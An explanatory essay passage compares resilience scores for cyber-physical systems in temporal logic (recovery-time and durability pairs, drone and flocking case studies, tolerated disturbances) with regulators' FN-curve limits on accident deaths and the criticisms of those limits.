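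Zimmermann (2023), in *Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics*, combines the five values with the probability bounds of PCTL and proves that checking a model still takes only polynomial time. For the machine with a 1% fault rate, however, the requirement that the machine is always ok with probability at least 0.9 gets the value 0011 at every repair rate above zero, even if the average repair takes a million steps. This is because faults keep occurring and repairs keep following them with probability 1.

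Neider and colleagues add deadlines to robust LTL. Their logic gives a system partial credit if it misses the deadline a few times and then always meets it. This credit doesn't distinguish the two repair rates, because both machines miss a five-step deadline infinitely often.

To tell the machines apart, a designer has to count violations. Anevlavis and colleagues discuss several ways to do this. One uses error functions that the designer supplies, while others average violations over time or give later ones less weight. If each faulty step carries a penalty of 1, the long-run average penalty per step is 0.020 at a repair rate of 0.5 and 0.091 at 0.1. The designer could also set a higher penalty for a fault that leaves a door unlocked than for one that dims a light.

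## Drone delivery and flocking: speed and duration of recovery

A recovery deadline limits how long a fault may last but does not prevent another from following immediately. A car that drifts out of its lane, returns within two seconds and drifts out again a moment later has met a two-second deadline. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, therefore require a system to recover quickly after a violation (recoverability) and then keep satisfying the condition for some time (durability).

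### One formula for both

For a condition φ, their requirement is

¬φ U[0,α] G[0,β) φ.

This means φ may fail for at most α steps and must then hold for at least β steps. If φ already holds at the start, it must hold for β steps from there. The formula belongs to signal temporal logic (STL), and φ can be any STL formula.

Chen and colleagues explain why simpler formulas won't do:

- Safety, G φ, doesn't allow even a brief violation.
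- Reachability, F φ, is true if φ holds for a single step.
- Progress, G (¬φ → F φ), requires a return after every violation, but the return can be just as short.
- Stability, F[0,α] G[0,β) φ, requires a lasting recovery that starts within α steps, but it doesn't have to be the first recovery.

Stability comes closest to resilience. Suppose φ fails at step 0, holds at steps 1 and 2, fails at steps 3 to 5, holds at steps 6 to 8, and fails at step 9. With α = 6 and β = 3, the stability formula is true because the recovery at step 6 lasts three steps, but the resilience formula is false because the first recovery lasts only two. Chen and colleagues count only the first recovery because they want to measure how long it took and how long it lasted, and with several recoveries it would be unclear which one to measure.

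### Two numbers for each recovery

The score is a pair:

(α − steps until φ holds, steps for which φ then holds − β).

The first number is the time to spare before the deadline, and the second is the holding time beyond the minimum. The signal above is a worked example from Chen, Paoletti and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems*, a follow-up by the same group. With α and β both set to 2, its scores are:

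| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ | fails | holds | holds | fails | fails | fails | holds | holds | holds |
| Steps until φ holds | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steps it then holds | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Score | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, −1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 0) | (2, −1) |

The violation at step 0 meets both limits, and recovery takes one step less than allowed. The violation at step 3 ends one step late. Steps 2 and 8 have a negative score even though φ holds there, because φ is about to fail again.

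This affects formulas that apply the requirement throughout a period. "Always resilient" is stricter than Chen and colleagues describe. They say it requires every recovery in the period to meet both limits, but it also applies at the last step before a new violation. If β is 2 or more, any system that satisfies φ and then violates it during the period fails, however well it recovers. A designer who wants to tolerate repeated violations should apply the requirement only at steps where φ fails.

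### Ranking the pairs

A ranking that agrees with the formula has to put (1, 1) above (−2, 3), because a system that scores (1, 1) met both limits, while one that scores (−2, 3) recovered two steps too late. Pareto dominance, the usual way to compare pairs, ranks neither above the other, because it requires the higher pair to be at least as good on both numbers and better on one.

Chen and colleagues therefore compare signs first. A positive number counts as 1, zero as 0 and a negative number as −1, and the pair with the higher total wins. For example, (1, 1) has a total of 2 and beats (−2, 3), which has a total of 0. Pareto dominance applies only when the totals are equal, and it can still leave pairs unranked. The method keeps both (2, 5) and (3, 3), for example, because the first holds for longer and the second recovers faster.

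The score of a compound formula can therefore be a set of pairs. "Always" keeps the worst pairs, which are (2, −1) and (−1, 1) over steps 0 to 8 of the signal above. "Eventually" keeps the best, which over the same steps is (2, 1).

Comparing signs first makes the two limits act as thresholds again. A system that recovers one step late and stays recovered for one step too few scores (−1, −1), and its signs add up to −2. One that recovers 1,000 steps late but stays recovered for one step more than required scores (−1,000, 1), and its signs add up to 0, so it ranks higher. Even among systems that meet both limits, (1, 1) ranks above (0, 50), because recovering exactly on the deadline counts for less than recovering one step early.

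### The drone

In the first case study, a simulated drone delivers packages to two rooftops during a 130-second flight. Its load makes it spiral on the way up, and it repeatedly comes too close to a building. Both limits are 4 seconds.

| Rule | Score with the whole rule as φ | Score with the momentary condition as φ |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay below 120 m | (4, 126) | (4, −4) |
| Within 43 s, start a 1-second hover at the first rooftop | (0.1, 45.5) | (3.95, −3.5), (4, −3.55) |
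| Within 65 s, start a 3-second hover at the second rooftop | (−0.2, 65.05) | (3.95, −1.35), (4, −1.4), (−0.2, 3.05) |
| Always stay 1.5 m from buildings | (−73.3, 48.7) | (−0.25, 5.8), (4, −4) |

(For the second rooftop, the paper's text gives all three pairs in the last column but its table gives only the third.)

The middle and right-hand columns differ in where the designer puts temporal operators such as "always". In the last row, both columns describe the same flight. The middle column treats "always stay 1.5 metres away" as the condition to recover, which the drone does only after its last violation, at 77.3 seconds, 73.3 seconds late. The right-hand column measures how quickly the drone regained its distance after each violation. The worst violation began at 8.4 seconds and lasted 4.25 seconds, a quarter of a second too long, and the drone then kept its distance for 9.8 seconds.

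The pair (4, −4) comes from the last instant of the flight, when no time is left to keep satisfying any requirement. It appears even for the height limit, which the drone never broke.

### The flock

The second study simulates 30 birds for 500 seconds. During three 50-second periods, the simulation randomly displaces 20 of the birds by up to 20 metres. One rule requires the birds to be close together, as measured by a score based on the distances between them, at some point in every 60 seconds. The other requires them to form a single connected group equally often. Both limits are 30 seconds.

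When φ is the whole rule, the score is (−239.4, 200.6) for closeness and (−239.3, 200.7) for the single group. When φ is the momentary condition, closeness has four scores, (−42.1, 17.8), (−21.8, 15.3), (−19, 13.4) and (30, −30), and the single group has two, (−42.7, 17.2) and (30, −30). The pair (30, −30) again comes from the end of the run.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the flock is resilient to repeated disturbances. It does re-form, but much more slowly than their limit allows. At 130.2 seconds, during the first disturbance, the birds still needed another 72.7 seconds to form a single group. They formed it about 53 seconds after the disturbance ended.

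The flock then stayed together for 47.2 seconds, until 250.1 seconds. The second disturbance began at 250 seconds, so this durability mostly reflects when the researchers scheduled that disturbance. The drone's score of 126 for height is likewise just the length of the flight minus the 4-second limit. Durability is informative about a system only if the observation is long enough and the disturbances are typical of normal use.

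### A controller that maximises both

The follow-up paper presents ResilienC, a controller that plans for the fastest recovery and the longest holding time together. At each step, it finds the plan with the longest holding time, then requires a faster recovery and solves again, until no faster recovery is possible. This yields every pair of recovery and holding times in which neither can be improved without worsening the other. A decision rule picks one pair, the controller carries out the first action of the corresponding plan, and the process repeats. The method assumes linear dynamics.

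In the lane-keeping test, a car starts outside its lane and has to get back within a metre of the centre line and stay there for 0.2 seconds. It should recover this condition within 1.8 seconds and hold it for 2.5. At the first step, ResilienC finds three optimal plans:

| Plan | Time to recover | Holding time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2.0 s | 4.0 s | (−0.2, 1.5) |
| Intermediate | 1.7 s | 0.3 s | (0.1, −2.2) |
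| Aggressive | 1.6 s | 0.2 s | (0.2, −2.3) |

Each plan fails to meet one limit, so the ordering ranks them as equally good. The cautious plan then keeps satisfying the condition until the end of the prediction, while the aggressive one overshoots.

The decision rule has to supply the missing preference. Chen and colleagues test four rules over a full run:

- Preferring fast recovery gives (0.3, −2.1).
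- Preferring long holding gives (−0.2, 1.5).
- Choosing the pair closest to the best conceivable one also gives (−0.2, 1.5).
- An adaptive rule, which favours whichever goal is harder to achieve, gives (0, −1.9).

The paper describes the adaptive result as balanced, but its own order ranks that result below the others because 0 and −1 add up to −1.

In the second test, two battery-powered robots have to visit two delivery areas by set deadlines without running low on charge. The system must recover within 25 steps and then stay recovered for at least 20. If the robot with the slow charger charges first, the system recovers after 29 steps and stays recovered for 24, which gives a score of (−4, 4). If that robot skips charging, the system recovers after 16 steps, but the battery runs low 15 steps later, which gives a score of (9, −5). Choosing each action took 11.5 seconds on average, compared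 with 0.078 seconds for the car.

### The largest disturbance a system can take

*Temporal Logic Resilience for Dynamical Systems* (Saoud, Jagtap and Soudjani, 2024) uses "resilience" quite differently, to mean the largest disturbance under which a system is still sure to satisfy its specification. This value is zero if the system violates its specification even without a disturbance.

This differs from STL robustness, which measures how far a finished trajectory is from violation and ignores how disturbances build up. Suppose a room is at its target temperature and must stay within 1 degree of it. Each hour, any deviation shrinks by half, and the weather then shifts the temperature by at most ε degrees. Undisturbed, the room stays on target, so its robustness is 1 degree. But if the weather shifts the temperature by ε in the same direction every hour, the deviation approaches ε(1 + 1/2 +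 1/4 + …) = 2ε, so the largest tolerable disturbance is 0.5 degrees an hour.

Saoud and colleagues calculate that a nine-room building can meet one heating schedule if the outside temperature varies by up to 2.23 °C either way. For nonlinear systems, they can only find safe underestimates of such limits. For a car's cruise control, a linear approximation gives 0.0042 and a more exact solver gives 0.0121.

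*Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (Das, Monir and colleagues, 2026) extends the measure to continuous time and STL. In one example, a self-driving car must stay at least 3 metres from a fire truck at a junction. The car is guaranteed to keep this distance if disturbances change its speed by no more than 2.09 metres per second. If they change it by 3 metres per second, the two vehicles collide. *Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2025) applies the discrete-time measure to the parts of a larger system.

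Tolerated disturbance measures how much disturbance it takes to cause a violation, and the recovery pair describes what happens afterwards. Neither measures how severe the violation is. A disturbance that brings the car within 2.9 metres of the fire truck exceeds the limit just as one that causes a crash does.

### How deep, and at what exchange rate?

The recovery pair distinguishes a car that soon returns to its lane from one that never does, which a pass-or-fail verdict does not, but it doesn't measure how far the car strayed. The drone's 4.25-second violation gets the same score whether the drone passed 1.4 metres from the building or scraped the wall.

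In *Resilience as a Dynamical Property of Risk Trajectories in CPSoS*, Vogel and Langendörfer (2026) account for how high the risk rises as well as how long it lasts. They assume that after a disturbance the risk jumps to a peak r₀ and then decays as r₀e^(−λt), where λ is the rate of recovery. The total risk over time is then r₀/λ. A peak of 10 with λ = 2 and a peak of 2 with λ = 0.4 both give a total of 5. If the system counts as recovered once the risk falls to 1, the first takes 1.15 time units and the second 1.73. The first looks better by recovery time alone, although its peak is five times as high. The total treats doubling the peak as exactly as bad as halving the recovery rate. This equivalence would be wrong for a hazard that does no damage below some level and kills above it.

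The pair also doesn't specify how much duration a faster recovery is worth. Suppose a stakeholder in the lane-keeping example values recovering one second sooner as much as staying in the lane for k more seconds afterward. She should choose the cautious plan if k is below 9.5 and the aggressive plan if it is above. The intermediate plan is never best. Most people would probably choose the cautious plan, but the order doesn't rank it first. A constant k may also be too simple, because a second outside the lane matters more with oncoming traffic.

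Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *An STREL-based Formulation of Spatial Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, deliberately leave the same question open when they replace time with distance. In their example, a solar-powered rover has enough charge for 9 kilometres. It can reach one charging spot after 7 kilometres and then explore for 17 kilometres past other charging spots, or reach another after 8 kilometres and explore for 27. The method reports both options. If the rover has to explore for at least 25 kilometres, the options score (2, −8) and (1, 2), so the second is better.

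### Recovery under uncertainty

Each of these pairs describes a single, known trajectory. Nobody seems to have extended them to systems with random recovery times, and Vogel and Langendörfer leave random disturbances to future work.

The closest recent work, *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (Grover, Zubia and colleagues, 2026), uses the other meaning of resilience. It studies Markov decision processes in which a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, can override the policy's chosen action, and counts how many disturbances it takes to push the satisfaction probability below a required level. In one example it takes 1.1 disturbances on average, though some runs take two. All disturbances have equal weight, and the specification is still pass or fail.

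*Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (2025) presents a method for computing intervals that contain the future STL robustness of a random process with a chosen probability. The method could also work with time-based scores, so it might be able to predict recovery times.

The calculation is already easy for a simple model. Suppose the machine with a 1% fault rate from the discussion of recovery deadlines must recover from a fault within 5 steps and then work for 20. With a repair rate of 0.5, the probability of meeting both limits is 0.97 × 0.99¹⁹, or about 0.80. With a repair rate of 0.1, it is about 0.34. Both results are still satisfaction probabilities, but with two thresholds instead of one.

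## Accident limits that tighten with the number of deaths

Regulators of chemical plants and similar sites have used a separate probability limit for each number of deaths. The limits are lower for accidents that kill more people, so they take some account of severity even though every verdict is pass or fail.

### Curves of frequency against deaths

Risk analysts plot the yearly frequency F(N) of accidents that kill N or more people, and call the result an FN-curve. Suppose a chemical site could have a fire that kills 10 people, with a frequency of 8 in a million per year, or an explosion that kills 200, with a frequency of 0.1 in a million per year. F(N) is 8.1 in a million for N up to 10, because both accidents kill at least that many people. It is 0.1 in a million for N from 11 to 200, and zero above that.

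A criterion line sets the highest tolerable F(N) for every N. An engineering textbook, TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, gives the usual form:

F(N) ≤ C / N^α.

If α is 1, an accident with ten times as many deaths has to be ten times rarer, which the textbook calls risk-neutral. If α is 2, it has to be a hundred times rarer. The textbook's reason for the steeper line is that the public may mind 1,000 deaths in one explosion more than 1,000 deaths in separate traffic accidents.

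The Dutch guideline for hazardous sites uses C = 0.001 and α = 2, and applies to accidents with 10 or more deaths. In PCTL, with time in years and "deaths" meaning the number killed in a single accident, three of its limits are:

- P≤0.00001 [ F≤1 (deaths ≥ 10) ]
- P≤0.0000001 [ F≤1 (deaths ≥ 100) ]
- P≤0.000000001 [ F≤1 (deaths ≥ 1,000) ]

(Here F≤1 is the temporal operator "within one year", not the frequency F(N). For events this rare, the yearly frequency and the probability of at least one accident in a year are practically equal.)

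The example site satisfies all three formulas but still breaks the guideline. The limit for 200 deaths is 0.001/200², or 1 in 40 million, and the explosion is four times as frequent. The guideline is therefore a family of pass-or-fail properties, one for each number of deaths, and a site has to satisfy all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues mention limits on accidents of a given size, which could take the same form.

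### The Dutch and British rules today

The Dutch line was always a reference value, which authorities could exceed if they justified the decision. It was removed from national law when the Environment and Planning Act took effect in January 2024. NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020) explains that the Act no longer makes the calculated curve compulsory, but authorities must still take account of the chance that an accident kills ten or more people.

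Some provinces have kept the line in their own rules. Under one policy rule in the Provinciaal blad (2023), the provinces' official gazette, the provincial executive compares a site's calculated group risk with the old value when it assesses a permit. Provincie Zuid-Holland has moved the definition into its own policy rules, which previously referred to national law. The Act also created zones around hazardous sites and transport routes in which authorities consider extra protection for new buildings, such as explosion-resistant construction. Den Breejen (2025), in *Groepsrisico beschouwen voor de afweging van maatregelen bij transportroutes*, observes that authorities often consult the group risk when considering this protection too, and questions whether that makes sense.

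Britain's official limit is a single point instead of a line. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, proposed that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. HSE based the figure on the oil and chemical installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the figure may not suit very different risks, such as burst dams or crushes in stadiums. The document is now in the National Archive, but HSE said in June 2025 that it was republishing the framework online and did not intend to change its principles.

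HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a now-withdrawn circular for inspectors, extends the point to other numbers of deaths by assuming a line with α = 1, which gives a limit of 0.01/N.

| Deaths in one accident | Dutch guideline, per year | British limit with α = 1, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
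| 1,000 or more | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 |

The gap is smaller in practice than it looks in the table because the British limit only marks where a risk becomes intolerable. Below it, operators still have to reduce the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. The circular assumes that a risk becomes "broadly acceptable" at about a hundredth of the limit. For ten deaths, that level is 1 in 100,000, the same as the Dutch guideline. For larger accidents, the Dutch guideline is stricter.

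### Two tolerable systems that add up to something better

The main criticism of these lines comes from Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* They argue that the lines can lead to conclusions that are unreasonable and inconsistent with one another.

Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, restate the argument with a worked example. They measure a system by the largest ratio of its accident frequency to the limit at any number of deaths, and a system passes if this ratio is at most 1. If the limit is 1/N per year, where N is the number of deaths, a system that kills 10 people once every ten years on average is exactly at the limit, and so is one that kills 100 people once every hundred years on average. If a regulator judges the two systems together, consistency requires adding their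 limits, which gives 2/N.

| | 10 or more deaths: frequency | 10 or more deaths: limit | 100 or more deaths: frequency | 100 or more deaths: limit | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |
| System 2 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Both | 0.11 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.55 |

Two systems that are each just tolerable should also be just tolerable as a pair, but together they use only 55% of the pair's limit. An operator could exploit this, because if both systems became 1.8 times as dangerous, each would fail on its own but the pair would still pass.

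The same arithmetic conflicts directly with the independence axiom. Suppose an operator tosses a coin each year to decide which of the two systems to run. Every frequency halves and the limit stays at 1/N, so the ratio is again 0.55. Somebody who finds the two systems equally good should find the coin toss exactly as good as either, but the ratio makes it look much safer than both. A limit on expected deaths treats all three alike, because each system causes one death a year on average and so does the coin toss. Running both systems causes two.

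This argument interprets "just tolerable" as indifference, which a regulator who uses the line only to filter out the worst sites might not accept. The complaint about unreasonable conclusions doesn't depend on that interpretation. Høj's *F-N Criterion lines* compares systems on a line of 0.01/N, the same as the extended British one. A system with only one kind of accident that exactly meets the limit causes an average of 0.01 deaths a year, whatever the size of the accident. A system whose curve touches the line at every N also passes, but causes an average of 0.075 deaths a year.

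To see where the 0.075 comes from, note that an accident with k deaths counts once in each of F(1), F(2) and so on up to F(k). Adding up the whole curve therefore counts it k times:

expected deaths per year = F(1) + F(2) + F(3) + …

For a curve that follows the line up to 1,000 deaths, this is 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000), or about 0.075.

A system fails if its only possible accident kills 100 people and is 5% more frequent than the line allows. It has 0.0105 expected deaths a year, yet the system with seven times as many passes. Greater aversion to large accidents can't justify this, because the passing system is more likely to kill N or more people for every N except 96 to 100. Someone could agree with the verdict only if the difference between 95 and 100 deaths mattered far more to them than any other. Such a person would have the step-shaped utility that a pass-or-fail limit implies.

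The Dutch slope has the same defect. If harm rises with the square of the number of deaths, a site that follows the Dutch line from 10 to 1,000 deaths causes about ten times as much expected harm as a site with only one kind of accident, exactly at the limit.

Evans and Verlander recommend minimising expected harm instead. The curve already contains the probabilities this requires. If u(N) is the harm of an accident with N deaths, and u(0) is zero, then

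expected harm = Σ F(N) × (u(N) − u(N − 1)).

This is a weighted sum of the violation probabilities for all severity levels. A criterion line compares each probability with its limit and keeps only the worst ratio, much as "always" in STL keeps only the worst moment of a run.

### How users of the lines reply

HSE replies that its criteria are guidelines for people with common sense and "not intended to be rigid benchmarks". It concedes that the curves have drawbacks but has found them helpful in the absence of much else. TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria*, written for industry, also defends the curves. It argues that they show clearly how frequency relates to the size of accidents, and that a steep line discourages designers from choosing plants that could kill many people at once.

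This is a good reason to draw the curve, but a weaker reason to use the line as a limit. An official who overrides an unreasonable verdict must be relying on some other judgement of how bad the accidents are. Software that checks a list of probability bounds can't make that judgement. An optimiser that has to meet the line while keeping costs down isn't rewarded for staying below the limit at any number of deaths, so its solution may be close to Høj's worst case.

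A better reply is that the limit is only part of the decision. Below the British limit, an operator has to compare the cost of each safety measure with its benefit, and HSE valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in its circular, in 2008 prices. The operator may refuse a measure only if its cost is more than a certain multiple of its benefit. That multiple starts at 1 and rises with the risk, and the circular mentions a suggested maximum of 10. A measure that would prevent 0.2 deaths over the life of a plant is worth £330,000, so an operator near the limit might have to spend up to £3.3 million on it. This part of the British system is graded, and it applies to most of the sites that pass.

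The circular also moved the limit towards Evans and Verlander's position. Because recent research had questioned giving extra weight to large accidents, it told inspectors to base their judgements on expected deaths. It put the boundary of tolerable risk at 75,000. The unit appears to be deaths per million years, because adding up the frequencies on the British line from 1 to 1,000 deaths gives 0.075 deaths a year. This change removes the inconsistency but is more lenient towards sites with only one kind of accident. If that accident would kill 100 people, it could happen 7.5 times as often as the line allows before the site reached the new boundary.

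### Do people mind one large accident more than many small ones?

For a site with one kind of accident, F ≤ C/N^α is the same condition as F × N^α ≤ C, so the slope of the line acts as an exponent on the number of deaths, as Høj points out. At the Dutch slope, one accident with 100 deaths counts as much as 10,000 accidents with one death each.

Høj converts this into money at 7 million Swiss francs per death. With α = 2, an accident that kills 1,000 people costs 7 trillion francs, compared with 7 billion if every death counts equally. With α = 3 it costs 7,000 trillion, at least 70 times the yearly output of the world economy.

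Evidence about what people want gives little support to such exponents. In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, the psychologists Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) reviewed several empirical studies and concluded that the evidence did not justify modeling societal impact as any function of the number of deaths. They argue that an accident matters partly as a signal of future trouble. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time but did lasting damage to public trust in nuclear power.

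Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995), in *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, compared what people are willing to pay for safety on the London Underground and on the roads. Their results support a substantially higher value for safety on the Underground, where a single accident can kill many people. The difference came entirely from how much control passengers have, whether they take the risk voluntarily, and who is responsible for their safety, and the possibility of large accidents contributed nothing to it.

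British experience with domestic gas fits this explanation. The yearly risk of death from gas was about 1 in 1.5 million in the late 1990s, and HSE regards average risks below 1 in a million as very low. Gas accidents still caused public concern, particularly when landlords had put tenants at risk to avoid paying for a simple check, and HSE responded with firm enforcement.

Answers to questions about deaths also depend on the wording. In a 1981 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. One group of 155 chose between 400 certain deaths and a gamble with a one-third chance of no deaths and a two-thirds chance of 600. Both options average 400 deaths, and 78% chose the gamble, which implies an α below 1. Another group of 152 saw the same options described as lives saved, and 72% chose the certain outcome, which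 implies an α above 1. A regulator therefore can't safely estimate α from one survey question.

Neither paper supports the usual reason for a steep line, that people mind a death more when many others die in the same accident. Jones-Lee and Loomes's result suggests counting deaths equally within one setting, but giving more weight to deaths in settings where people have little control over the risk. Slovic and colleagues would not use the number of deaths as the main measure, because an accident's wider consequences may have little to do with how many people it kills.

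The choice of exponent can decide which hazard an operator removes. Suppose the example site can eliminate either the fire or the explosion, but not both. The fire causes 80 deaths per million years on average and the explosion causes 20. The site would meet the Dutch guideline only if it eliminated the explosion, although eliminating the fire would prevent four times as many deaths. Eliminating the explosion reduces expected harm more than eliminating the fire only if α is above about 1.46.

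Høj recommends leaving the exponent at 1 and estimating the indirect consequences of large accidents separately. For this site, removing the explosion would then be right only if its indirect consequences were at least as bad as 600 further deaths, assuming the fire has none. People can debate that figure using evidence on evacuations, lost homes and plant closures, but it is much harder to find evidence for an exponent. They could also assign some of the indirect harm to an explosion at night that killed nobody but led similar plants to close. A criterion line gives no weight to such an accident.
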